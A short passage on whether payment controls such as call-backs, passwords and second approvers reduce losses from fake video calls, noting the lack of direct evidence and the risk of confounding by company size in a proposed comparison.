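None of these sources contains direct evidence on whether call-backs, passwords or second approvers reduce losses from fake video calls. Ashraf proposes comparing companies that require a pause before payment with similar companies that don't, but has not run the comparison. Matching the companies would be important because large companies face more attacks and, according to the Association for Financial Professionals, have stronger controls. In the association's survey, 66% of large companies that experienced fraud lost money, compared with 48% of smaller ones, so a simple comparison could make good controls look harmful.
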